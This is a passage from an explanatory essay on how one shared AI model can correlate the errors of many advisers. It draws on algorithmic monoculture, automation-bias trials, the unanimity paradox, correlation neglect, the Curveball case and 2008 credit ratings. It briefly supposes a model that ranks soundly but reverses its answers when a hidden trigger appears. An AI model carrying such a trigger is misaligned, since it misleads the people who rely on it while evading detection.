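The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which rankings become less likely the more pairs of candidates they put in the wrong order. They also hold for three candidates when the errors in judging them follow a normal or Laplace distribution, but they can fail with Laplace errors and 15 candidates. In Plackett–Luce, another standard model, sharing an algorithm affects firms only through the algorithm's accuracy, so firms do best with the most accurate ranking available.

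The loss can also be small. In one example with three candidates and normally distributed errors, it was about 4 per cent of welfare. In an example with three firms, each firm's average payoff was 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. If the algorithm is much better than the human evaluators, sharing it causes no loss.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) show in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that when candidates' values are never negative, firms that each act in their own interest lose at most half of the best possible total value, for any number of firms and sources of advice. If other firms have already hired the candidates who account for most of the value in the best arrangement, the total is at least half the best. If most of that value is still available when each firm's turn comes, the firms could do reasonably well by switching to the sources they would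 use under the best arrangement. Since none of them gains by switching, they must already be doing at least as well.

The guarantee of half is weak, and it holds only if each source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than to reverse them, however it ranks the others. Without that condition, the loss has no limit, although Kleinberg and colleagues show that it grows gradually as a source becomes more biased. A model that usually ranks candidates soundly but reverses its rankings when a trigger is present would violate the condition in those cases.

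Firms that receive the same answer may also use it differently. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) gives the example of drug companies that all consult the same algorithm about promising compounds. Only one company can patent a given compound, so they have good reason not to all pursue the top-ranked one. The agencies that advise the minister have no such reason to differ, and an agency that gives the same wrong answer as the other four may even be blamed less than one that is wrong alone.

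Hiring also differs from advice because two firms cannot hire the same person, so a second, independent ranking can find someone the first overlooked. Five agencies can all give the minister the same answer, and the harm from their agreement falls mainly on her. Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem supports the general point that better individual decisions can make a worse collective one, but their 4 per cent figure does not measure her loss.

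### A forecasting crowd after ChatGPT

None of this shows how much weight real people give to a model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, an April 2026 preprint by Theodor Spiro, looked for a model's influence in crowd forecasts from Metaculus, a website where people give probabilities for future events.

Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been resolved. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, so three such models would be worth about 1.2 independent ones. Some of the models may have seen the answers in training, so Spiro flagged the 27 per cent of questions on which all three were extremely confident and right. Without those questions, the correlation was almost unchanged, at 0.78.

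The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors probably overstates how far they share mistakes. Each error is the gap between a probability and an outcome of 0 or 1, so part of it comes from the event's unpredictability. Two forecasters who said 50 per cent every time would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. Spiro contrasts the figure with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. If the range is roughly right for expert advisers, it is above 0.07, the correlation at which heavy use of the model stopped harming the ten agencies.

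To look for the models' influence on people, Spiro used 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. For each question he compared the crowd's last forecast before 1 November 2022 with its first after 1 February 2023. The crowd tended to move towards the models' answers (a correlation of 0.20), but this could have happened without the models' influence. A crowd learning from the news would have moved towards the actual outcome anyway, and the models' answers may have leaned the same way. Once Spiro allowed for movement towards the actual outcome, the estimate for movement towards the models' answers was 0.023 (95 per cent interval −0.027 to 0.073, p = 0.36). The spread of the crowd's forecasts did not shrink either.

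This pull roughly corresponds to w in the weighting model. A pull of 0.1 would mean that the crowd moved 10 per cent of the way from its old forecast to the models' answer, beyond what the outcome explained. Taken at face value, the result suggests that the crowd gave the models a weight of 7 per cent at most, and perhaps none.

But the test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it measured, and Spiro estimates that a reliable test would need about 500 questions. The second reading also came only two or three months after ChatGPT appeared. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not exist then, so forecasters could have consulted only earlier models, whose errors may have differed. All three tested models are now old, and people have had years to get used to asking their successors.

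The forecasters were also unusually good. The crowd's Brier score (the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome, where lower is better) was 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model, so they had little reason to defer to a model. The published crowd forecast is also a median that gives more weight to recent entries, and a median can stay the same even if a minority of forecasters copy a chatbot.

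In his last test, Spiro grouped the questions into five subjects and checked whether people and the models overestimated probabilities on the same ones. Before ChatGPT, they largely did, with a correlation of 0.87. On technology questions, for instance, both the crowd's and the models' forecasts were on average 25 percentage points too high. After ChatGPT, the correlation was −0.28, the opposite of what one would expect if people were absorbing the models' biases. But with only five subjects, and only six questions in one of them, the change could easily be due to chance.

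Spiro concludes that the models probably learned these biases from human writing. If so, the weighting model's assumption that an adviser's private errors are independent of the AI model's is too optimistic. An analyst who expects an exercise gets confirmation, but no independent check, from an assistant that learned from decades of commentary by people who expected exercises.

### What people do with wrong advice

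Experiments in which researchers deliberately supply wrong answers show more clearly how much of a model's error enters human advice. Many of these experiments involve doctors, who can fall back on their own training.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with doctors who had taken a course on AI. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the model was ChatGPT-4o. Each doctor diagnosed six cases and could consult or reject the model's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. The newsletter AI-Rx gives the average accuracy as 73.3 per cent for those doctors and 84.9 per cent for the others. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the first group's accuracy on those cases was about 23 percentage points lower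 than the second group's.

The comparison was with doctors who received sound advice, so it doesn't show whether wrong advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews a study of 223 health professionals and reports that incorrect AI advice pushed their accuracy well below what they achieved unaided. The review adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. Answers about a neighbour's intentions, for example, are very hard to check.

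The largest effect comes from a study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

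Experience helped, but not enough to protect a panel from error. If five very experienced readers saw the same wrong suggestion, and each had a 46 per cent chance of rating the mammogram correctly, a majority would be wrong in about 58 per cent of cases. However, the AI system was simulated, and the images with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate.

People resisted wrong AI advice much better in the ten datasets that *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled to compare ways of combining human and AI judgement. The data cover more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people, including experts such as dermatologists and lay people judging book reviews or news headlines. When a person had judged correctly and the AI disagreed, the person kept the right answer 80 per cent of the time. But when the person was wrong and the AI was right, the person accepted the correction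 only 34 per cent of the time.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how often a panel would be wrong. Suppose each of five advisers would be right 80 per cent of the time alone, and one in five of those who would have been right switches to the shared model's wrong answer. On questions the model gets wrong, each adviser is then right 64 per cent of the time and the majority is wrong 25 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent if nobody had asked the model. The real figure is probably higher, because questions a model gets wrong are often hard for people too.

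Berger and colleagues treat reluctance to accept correct advice as a fault, which it is for a single decision-maker. In the weighting model, though, some reluctance is useful, because agencies that rely on the AI less than is best for them individually come closer to the level of reliance that is best for the panel.

These results may differ from the radiologists' partly because of when people saw the AI's answer. Berger and colleagues looked at cases where someone's own answer conflicted with the AI's, whereas the radiologists could already see a suggestion when they rated each image. An analyst who types the evidence into an assistant before forming a view is in a similar position to the radiologists.

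Specialists may also benefit less from a model than other doctors do, while facing as much risk from its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. Biased output markedly reduced the benefit. If a shared model doesn't make a panel of specialists more accurate, its only effect could be to make their errors more correlated.

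### Whether ideas and forecasts become more alike

The model's influence may also show up as a narrower range of advice, even if nobody knows which answer is right. The best-known evidence comes from brainstorming. *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming*, a 2025 paper by Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch, reanalysed experiments by Lee and Chung in which lay people each submitted one idea for tasks such as choosing a gift.

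One task was to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94 per cent of the ideas from people who used ChatGPT overlapped with others. Nine people working separately named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In the human-only group, every idea was unique, according to Penn Today. Yet ChatGPT had improved individual ideas in the original experiments, much as a high w improves each agency's estimate. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that the loss of variety was unsurprising because the ideas "all come from the same underlying distribution".

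The participants used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Axios' *Study* (2025) reports that GPT-4's ideas varied more than GPT-3.5's but still far less than people's. Newer models may have narrowed the gap. Brainstorming also differs from advice, because similar advice is a problem only when it is wrong.

Researchers can look for shared errors in financial markets. In *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding*, Xiaoxue He used 21 complete ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 to study how the chatbot affects retail investors, who are lay users. Because the outages were unexpected, they give a better comparison than one between people who use ChatGPT and people who don't. The study concludes that generative AI turns individual investors' separate errors, which would otherwise cancel out, into a market-wide risk. This corresponds to moving error from the s²/n term of the weighting model to the a² term.

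*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that when Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT, analysts' earnings forecasts became less accurate and relied more on industry-wide information. This suggests that ChatGPT had been helping analysts tell companies apart. That should make forecasts for different companies in an industry less alike, but not necessarily different analysts' forecasts for the same company.

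Shanthikumar and Yoo, in *Beyond Automation*, found that analysts at investment banks that invested more in AI made better forecasts, differed more from their peers in those forecasts, and took part in more earnings calls. They explain that AI handles public documents, which leaves analysts more time to gather private information. In the weighting model, the weight on the AI model may have risen while s fell.

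A model can also correct an error that people share. Kimbrough, Subasi and Liu, in *AI-powered Analysts*, found that brokerages that used more AI made more accurate earnings forecasts, partly because AI reduced analysts' usual optimism. A less optimistic shared model will help a panel whose members are all too optimistic, even though averaging their private judgements won't.

But both studies compare firms, and a bank's own AI system may differ from its rivals'. Analysts could become bolder because each bank has a different tool, and the studies would then be weak evidence of what happens when every bank buys the same one.

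Xue, Zhang and Zhu (2025), in *Generative AI for Analysts*, studied a tool that many firms bought. In December 2023, the data company FactSet added an AI assistant called Mercury to its platform at no extra charge. The share of analysts' reports citing FactSet then rose from about a quarter to nearly half. Xue and colleagues compared reports that cited FactSet with those that did not, using 46,853 pairings of a report with a company it covered, from January 2022 to October 2024.

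After FactSet introduced its AI tool, Mercury, reports that cited FactSet drew on 26 per cent more distinct sources and covered 24 per cent more topics. But their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to other analysts' forecasts. The decline occurred mainly among analysts who covered complex portfolios, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. A statistical model that used the same information did not get worse, so the most likely cause is that busy analysts could not absorb everything the tool gave them.

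The study infers exposure to Mercury from citations rather than observing who used it. It also measures accuracy, not whether analysts' errors became more alike. Still, it shows that experts filter a model's output less well when they are short of time, and in a crisis all five of the minister's agencies would be short of time at once. Spiro suggests a randomised trial in which some forecasters have AI assistance and others don't. A version in which experts all consult one model and answer the same questions under time pressure could measure how far their errors become correlated.

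## What a decision-maker can infer when advisers agree

The minister sees five reports but not how much weight each analyst gave the model. When all five call the troop movements an exercise, she has to decide how much their agreement should reassure her. That depends more on how the agencies reached the same conclusion than on how many of them did.

### The odds after five matching reports

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest when written in odds:

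odds after the reports = odds before × P(these reports if it is an exercise) / P(these reports if it is an attack)

Suppose the minister at first thinks an exercise and an attack are equally likely, so the odds are 1 to 1. Each agency is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever is coming. If the agencies' errors are independent, all five say "exercise" with probability 0.9⁵ when it is an exercise and 0.1⁵ when it is an attack. Each report multiplies the odds by 9, so five reports bring them to 59,049 to 1 in favour of an exercise.

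If five agencies all repeat the answer of one AI model that is right 90 per cent of the time, the other four reports add no evidence to the first, and the odds that the answer is right stay at 9 to 1.

Whether the reports are independent could change her decision. Suppose leaving the reserves at home before a real attack would be 100 times as harmful as calling them up for an exercise. She should then call them up unless the odds of an exercise are better than 100 to 1. Five independent reports of an exercise would put the odds well above that, but five copies of one answer would leave them far below it, and she should call up the reserves.

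She will seldom know which case she is in. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the agencies worked independently and sees a 10 per cent chance that they all repeated the model. The odds against an attack are then about 62 to 1, compared with 59,049 to 1 if she were certain the agencies were independent. Independent agencies would all miss an attack once in 100,000 times, whereas agencies that copied the model would all miss it once in ten. The 10 per cent chance of copying therefore accounts for nearly all the risk that the five are wrong together, and with these costs she should call up the reserves.

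### Why twenty agreeing advisers can be less convincing than five

Agencies that normally work independently may still fall victim to a shared fault now and then, such as a trigger in the event itself. Suppose that on 1 per cent of questions the fault makes everyone wrong together. The calculation for five agreeing agencies becomes:

- if it is an exercise, all five say so with probability 0.99 × 0.9⁵, or 0.585
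- if it is an attack, all five say "exercise" with probability 0.99 × 0.1⁵ + 0.01, or 0.010

The odds are about 58 to 1. When twenty agencies agree, the first probability drops to 0.120 while the second stays at 0.010, so the odds fall to about 12 to 1.

Twenty honest advisers who each err one time in ten would all agree only 12 per cent of the time, whereas the fault in their shared model makes them agree every time. Unanimity is therefore evidence of the fault, and raises its probability from 1 per cent to 1.7 per cent when five advisers agree and to 7.7 per cent when twenty do. In this example, the odds that unanimous advisers are right peak at 66 to 1 with three advisers. When 44 or more all say that an attack is only an exercise, they are more likely to be wrong than right.

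A dissenting report would reassure the minister, because it rules out a fault that makes all five agencies wrong. If four agencies say "exercise" and one says "attack", the odds of an exercise are 729 to 1, more than twelve times as high as when all five say "exercise".

In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) worked out the general result, often called the paradox of unanimity. Their main example is a police identity parade, in which a witness tries to pick the culprit from a line of people. Drawing on an earlier experiment, they assumed that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one 13 per cent of the time. They also assumed that 1 per cent of parades are biased, perhaps because the suspect looks different from everyone else, and that witnesses at a biased parade pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time, guilty or not. If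 the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94 per cent with three unanimous witnesses, then falls as more witnesses agree. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues connect this to a rule of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all 23 judges voted to convict. In their model of such a trial, the probability of guilt falls as the vote approaches unanimity, so the rule makes statistical sense. The Talmud gives a different reason, that the court must delay sentencing until the next day in the hope of finding new points for the defence. The model also leaves out the judges' discussions with one another.

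A computing example in the same paper shows how a shared fault limits the value of repetition. Encryption programs often need to check whether a large number is prime. A standard test catches a non-prime at least three times in four, so 64 repetitions should reduce the chance of missing one to about 1 in 10³⁸. But all the repetitions run on one computer, and Gunn and colleagues estimate that over a month there is about a 1 in 4 trillion chance that a stray memory error will make the program accept every number. Beyond a certain point, repeating the test on that computer does almost nothing to reduce the chance of a wrong answer.

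### What kind of fault makes agreement suspicious

The minister's figures are for a fault that makes every adviser wrong. The fault that Gunn and colleagues consider is milder, because a biased identity parade gives no evidence about guilt. With a fault of that kind, the odds fall towards even but never below. This fits the invented case better, since a model that gives too much weight to a calendar of exercises will output "exercise" whether or not an attack is coming. The table compares several faults, each affecting 1 per cent of questions, and gives the odds of an exercise when all the advisers say "exercise".

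| Agreeing advisers | No shared fault | Fault makes everyone wrong | Fault makes everyone say "exercise" | Fault misleads each adviser 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8.2 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| 3 | 729 | 66 | 67 | 118 |
| 5 | 59,049 | 58 | 59 | 178 |
| 20 | 12 billion billion | 12 | 13 | 1,044 |
| 50 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 0.5 | 1.5 | 36,000 |

In the last column the odds keep rising as the panel grows. Unanimity becomes less convincing in a larger panel only if the fault makes advisers agree more often than honest work does. Here an honest adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, so a fault that misleads each adviser less than 90 per cent of the time will leave more dissenters than honest work would, and further agreement is still evidence that the advice is right.

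Human judgement may therefore protect the minister more than the paradox suggests. In the mammogram study described earlier, very experienced radiologists were wrong 54 per cent of the time when they saw a wrong suggestion. If a shared fault misled each of five advisers that often, their agreement would be worth about 1,250 to 1. This figure assumes they resist the model independently, which is doubtful when they trained together and expect the same thing.

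A fault can also be more common when one answer is true than when the other is. Gunn and colleagues give the example of a test that identifies where ancient pots were made. If 80 per cent of the pots that confuse the test come from Britain, a long run of identical results leaves an 80 per cent chance that the pot is British. In the minister's case, the neighbouring state might publish a false calendar to hide a real attack. A fault that makes every adviser say "exercise" might then be four times as common before an attack as before an exercise. As more advisers agreed, the odds of an exercise would fall towards 1 to 4.

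### How often honest advisers should disagree

If too much agreement is suspicious, the minister needs to know how much to expect. Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often independent advisers should visibly split, which they define as at least two votes on each side. For K advisers who are each right with probability p and wrong with probability q, they subtract the chance of every outcome with at most one dissenter:

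chance of a split = 1 − qᴷ⁻¹(Kp + q) − pᴷ⁻¹(Kq + p)

If twenty advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time and err independently, at least two will dissent on about 61 per cent of questions, although the majority will almost never be wrong. On a panel of five, at least two will dissent on only 8 per cent of questions, but at least one will on 41 per cent. Regular disagreement among a minister's advisers may therefore simply mean that they are honest.

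Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of such splits a "dissent deficit" and propose it as a sign that advisers depend on one another. They used the one-factor model to simulate panels of 14 advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time.

| Latent correlation | Panel visibly splits | All 14 wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% of questions | 1 in 20 million |
| 0.2 | 82.5% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.5 | 63% | 1 in 66 |

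The minister can count how often her advisers split without knowing who was right. But she needs to know roughly how accurate they are to work out how many splits to expect, and easy questions can make independent advisers look dependent. If five independent agencies are each right 90 per cent of the time, ten unanimous answers in a row would happen in only about one in 194 such runs. If easier questions raise each agency's accuracy to 99 per cent, the same run has a 61 per cent chance. Knowing the advisers' average accuracy isn't enough, because the split rate also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. When Sasahara and colleagues mixed easy and hard questions while keeping average accuracy at 70 per cent, the split rate for 14 independent advisers fell from 95 to 73 per cent.

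Differences in skill can have the same effect. Suppose four agencies are right 98 per cent of the time and a fifth only 58 per cent. Their average is again 90 per cent, but most disagreements are now the weak agency dissenting alone, so the panel splits three to two on 3.4 per cent of questions instead of 8.1 per cent. A decision-maker who counted these splits would suspect dependence even though the agencies err independently.

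The measure can also miss dependence. In one of Sasahara and colleagues' counterexamples, four advisers are all right on 50 per cent of questions, split two against two on 40 per cent and all wrong on 10 per cent. Their errors are clearly correlated, yet independent advisers of the same accuracy would split evenly on only 26 per cent of questions.

A rare trigger would be even harder to detect this way. A fault that makes all five agencies wrong on 1 per cent of questions lowers the share of questions with any dissent only from 41.0 to 40.5 per cent. The minister could watch her agencies disagree for years and see nothing unusual before the fault affected an important decision. The dissent deficit is better suited to finding agencies that routinely copy a model, but nobody has yet validated it on a real panel, and Sasahara and colleagues offer only theory and simulation.

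### Whether people discount repeated evidence

All this assumes the minister reasons correctly about shared sources. In practice, people tend to treat reports from a shared source as independent evidence, a mistake known as correlation neglect.

Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, mostly with students. Participants earned money for accurately guessing how many items were in an imaginary container. Four computers, A to D, each produced an independent estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other group saw A's estimate and three averages, each of A's estimate and one other computer's. Both groups had the same information, because the second group could use A's estimate to work out the other three from the averages.

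In one round the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and their average was 7.75. The second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. Someone who averaged those messages would guess 9.88, which gives A's estimate of 12 five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter. The median guess was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. The groups differed significantly in nine of the ten rounds.

In their online appendix, Enke and Zimmermann give each person a neglect score, where 0 means fully correcting for the repetition and 1 means ignoring it. The median was 0.68 for people who saw the averages and 0.05 for those who saw the separate estimates. Most people scored near 0 or 1. At the ordinary stakes, people who saw the averages earned about €2.70 less than those who saw the separate estimates, a gap of almost half the average payment for accuracy. Tripling the stakes did not reduce the neglect.

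Difficulty with the mathematics was not the main reason participants neglected the correlation. With only two computers and two messages, the neglect disappeared. It returned when the researchers kept the two computers but spread their estimates over four messages, even though one of the messages was the correct answer. Most people also answered correctly when they worked through rounds of both kinds and so had reason to notice the difference. This suggests the minister would do better if someone pointed out that her five reports shared a source. But the participants had a diagram of how the computers were connected and had passed a quiz on it. The minister has had neither the diagram nor the quiz, and perhaps nobody has told her about the model.

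She might not learn from experience either. In the example above, the true number was 10, so the mistaken guess of 9.88 was closer to it than the correct inference of 7.75. Enke and Zimmermann also ran a trading experiment in which participants learned the true value after every round but still improved little. Working in a group may not help much. Sasahara and colleagues cite recent experiments by Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas in which both individuals and small groups often treated misleading, correlated signals as independent.

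### How people respond to several AI advisers

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) examined what people do when several AI systems agree. In its study of panel size, 260 online workers in Japan each made 50 yes-or-no predictions about someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted a second meeting. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AIs, and answered again. The AIs were decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple tests, and each was right 70 per cent of the time. GPT-4o put their reasons into plain language.

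The table shows how often people in the five-AI group switched to the majority's answer when their own first answer was different.

| Task | All five AIs agreed | Four agreed | Three agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

For reoffending and dating, a single dissenting AI cut switching sharply. For income, the drop from five to four was not statistically significant.

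Following a unanimous panel was often sensible, because the AIs were more accurate when they agreed. But when three AIs all gave the same wrong answer, only 21 to 42 per cent of people who had first answered correctly kept their answer, depending on the task. When one of the three disagreed with a wrong majority, 60 to 75 per cent kept it.

The researchers did not assign the level of agreement, which depended on what the decision trees predicted. People may also have felt unsure about the profiles that misled all three trees, so agreement may not explain all of the difference. The study still helps somewhat in judging how the minister might react. Participants also became more confident after unanimous advice and less confident when the panel was closely divided. A shared fault would therefore tend to make her most confident when she most needed to doubt the reports. However, she would be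 reading the work of human agencies, and might find their agreement more persuasive than agreement among decision trees.

### Curveball and the Iraq weapons assessment

American intelligence agencies faced a human version of this problem before the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In October 2002 they told the government that Iraq had biological weapons, having previously judged only that it could have them. The WMD Commission's official *Report to the President* (2005) traced the judgement about Iraq's biological weapons programme mainly to one informant, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who later proved to be a fabricator.

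An informant known as Curveball was the source of almost 100 reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*. Vice Admiral Lowell Jacoby, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, wrote in a 2005 memo, *CURVEBALL Background*, that Curveball claimed to have managed a project to build mobile weapons laboratories. The WMD Commission acknowledged that investigators who searched Iraq after the invasion found no evidence of such laboratories. If an informant is right 90 per cent of the time and tells the same story in 100 reports, the odds that the story is true are still 9 to 1.

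The error also spread to chemical weapons, a subject on which Curveball claimed no knowledge. An analyst told the Commission that Curveball's account had encouraged chemical weapons experts to be bolder, and that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on" the confidence about biological ones. So two judgements that seemed to support each other depended partly on the same source.

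Investigators could at least discover this dependence by tracing the reports to a known informant and counting them. An agency's finished report may not mention that an analyst consulted an AI model, and neither the minister nor a later inquiry can make the same count unless someone records which model it was. The reports may also look unrelated, because each analyst receives a differently worded answer and adds her own evidence.

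However, knowing the source was not enough. According to the Commission's findings, excerpted by OnTheIssues, the defence intelligence service handling Curveball's reports did not even try to validate them, and analysts resisted signs of trouble because he supported what they already assumed about Iraq. The minister's agencies could be just as attached to a model that confirms their expectations.

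Her position is better in one respect. Curveball supplied the supposed facts, and a hundred reports of his story contained no evidence beyond his word. Her agencies have mostly separate raw intelligence, and the model only helps them interpret it. Their five reports may therefore contain much independent evidence even if the agencies did not reach their shared conclusion independently. She could learn more from the satellite pictures and intercepts behind each report than from the number of agencies that agree.

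## Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Before the 2008 financial crisis, the three large agencies rating American mortgage investments (Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch) and the banks' own analysts nearly all made the same mistake at the same time. A shared formula was only part of the reason. Investors had seemed better protected than people who relied on the many reports based on a single source, Curveball, because they could consult several agencies and analysts.

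### How risky loans became top-rated securities

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. The best grade is AAA, and grades of BBB− and above are investment grade. *The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) reproduces Fitch's estimates that 0.19 per cent of AAA corporate bonds default within ten years, compared with 3.74 per cent of BBB bonds.

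To turn home loans into securities, a bank pools thousands of them and sells claims on the repayments. It ranks the claims in layers called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and each higher tranche loses money only after the one below it is wiped out.

Coval and colleagues explain the effect with two bonds that each pay $1 or nothing and have a 10 per cent chance of default. The bonds are pooled, and the pool is divided into a junior tranche, which fails if either bond defaults, and a senior tranche, which fails only if both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1 per cent of the time and the junior one 19 per cent. But if the bonds always default together, both tranches fail 10 per cent of the time, so neither is safer than a single bond. The senior investor is like the minister, who misses an attack only if all her agencies are wrong together.

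Banks found the lower tranches of mortgage securities hard to sell. *The CDO Machine*, a chapter of the US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's 2011 report, describes how they gathered BBB tranches from many mortgage securities into a new pool and divided that pool into tranches too, creating a collateralised debt obligation, or CDO. The rating agencies gave most of the CDO a AAA rating, reasoning that if one mortgage security went bad, another had only a very small chance of going bad at the same time. Roughly 60 per cent of all structured products eventually had a AAA rating, compared with less than 1 per cent of corporate bond issues.

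### How correlation changes the risk of a top tranche

The one-factor model used earlier for advisers also works for loans. The shared influence is now the state of the economy or of house prices, and the private influence is each borrower's luck. The table applies the model to a very large pool in which 5 per cent of loans default on average over ten years. It assumes defaulted loans pay nothing, so a tranche above 20 per cent of the pool loses money only if more than 20 per cent of the loans default. The last column gives the best rating such a tranche could earn, based on Fitch's ten-year default rates.

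| Latent correlation between loans | Chance that more than 20% default | Best rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01% | AAA |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | AA+ |
| 0.20 | 2.3% | A− |
| 0.30 | 4.3% | BBB− |

These figures are illustrative and do not describe any real pool. In this example, an agency that assumed a correlation of 0.05 when the true one was 0.30 could understate the risk of the top tranche by a factor of nearly 400, even if it judged the average borrower perfectly.

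Coval and colleagues ran a fuller simulation, with pools of 100 bonds that each had a 5 per cent chance of default over five years and repaid half their value if they defaulted. The top tranche made up 88 per cent of each pool and earned a AAA rating. The researchers then built a CDO from the middle tranches of 40 such pools, and its own middle tranche also earned AAA. When they raised the default correlation within each pool from 0.20 to 0.40, the CDO's middle tranche fell to the B range, well below investment grade. At 0.60 it fell to C, the bottom of Fitch's scale.

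Their correlation is on a different scale from the table's. Their results match a latent correlation of about 0.04, so their 0.20 appears to be each bond's correlation with the shared influence, which is the square root of the latent correlation. On the table's scale, an increase from about 0.04 to 0.16 reduced a AAA tranche to the B range.

Misjudging the default rate could do as much harm as misjudging the correlation. Raising the chance of default from 5 to 7.5 per cent cut the same tranche's rating from AAA to BBB−. The top tranches of the original pools were much less sensitive. Doubling the default rate lowered their rating but reduced their expected value by only 0.01 per cent.

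CDOs were more fragile because pooling had already removed most of the risk specific to individual borrowers. In a pool of thousands of loans, individual bad luck largely cancels out, so the middle tranche fails mainly because of something that affects borrowers everywhere. Suppose a large CDO holds BBB tranches that each have a 3.74 per cent chance of failing. At a latent correlation of 0.3, the chance that more than half of them fail is about 0.06 per cent, easily low enough for a AAA rating. But if the original pools are all large and similar and depend on the same national house prices, the tranches fail together, and the chance rises to 3.74 per cent, the same as for a single tranche.

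Standard & Poor's used a correlation of 0.3 for securities backed by the same kind of loan. The agency had little data on mortgage securities and chose the figure it used for companies in the same industry, according to *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013).

### The downgrades

*Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (Inside Mortgage Finance, 2010) quotes the chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission as saying that Moody's gave its top rating to 9,029 mortgage securities in 2006. The Commission's final report found that 83 per cent of the mortgage securities given a top rating that year were later downgraded.

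In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31 per cent of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, including 14 per cent of those that started at AAA. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs that year, and 27 of them fell to below investment grade, or "junk". On one day in January 2008, Standard & Poor's downgraded or placed on watch more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee.

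A downgraded security does not necessarily lose money. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that the agencies had mostly been right about AAA mortgage securities, according to the John Locke Foundation's *Maybe the Ratings Agencies Weren't to Blame for the Great Recession* (2018). Investors who bought early and held on made money, while those who bought lower grades or later issues tended to do worse. This is compatible with the Commission's 83 per cent because a AAA security can be downgraded after a tiny increase in expected losses.

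The losses that threatened large firms came disproportionately from CDOs built out of mortgage securities. According to MacKenzie and Spears, Citigroup lost $34 billion on these CDOs, the insurer AIG lost $33 billion, Merrill Lynch lost $26 billion and the Swiss bank UBS lost $22 billion.

### Dependence among loans and among judges

The rating agencies underestimated how likely mortgages were to default together. A single agency could have made this factual error, but it became a failure of the whole system because the other agencies, the banks and most investors made it too.

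Either kind of dependence can occur without the other. If the loans had really been independent, the agencies' use of the same formula would have done little harm. If the loans were correlated but the agencies had erred separately, at least one agency would probably have refused a AAA rating, giving investors a reason to look closer. In the minister's case, the correlation between loans is like the facts she is asking about, and the correlation between agencies is like her advisers' reliance on one AI model.

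Coval and colleagues note that all three rating agencies' CDO software used versions of the Gaussian copula, which links the chances of separate defaults through normally distributed hidden scores, as the one-factor model does. The agencies also relied on historical records of defaults. The records for subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) began only in the 1990s and covered a period of almost constantly rising house prices and one mild recession. Most CDOs had ratings from at least two agencies, and the Commission remarks that the agencies' views "tended to be in sync".

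Many investors added no judgement of their own. Wing Chau, who ran firms that managed CDOs, told the Commission that he relied on the agencies and that the consistency of their ratings had lulled him. MacKenzie and Spears describe another CDO firm that had no correlation model, where a senior figure stared blankly when asked which one the firm had used. A firm could download an agency's software to check whether a planned CDO would get its AAA tranches.

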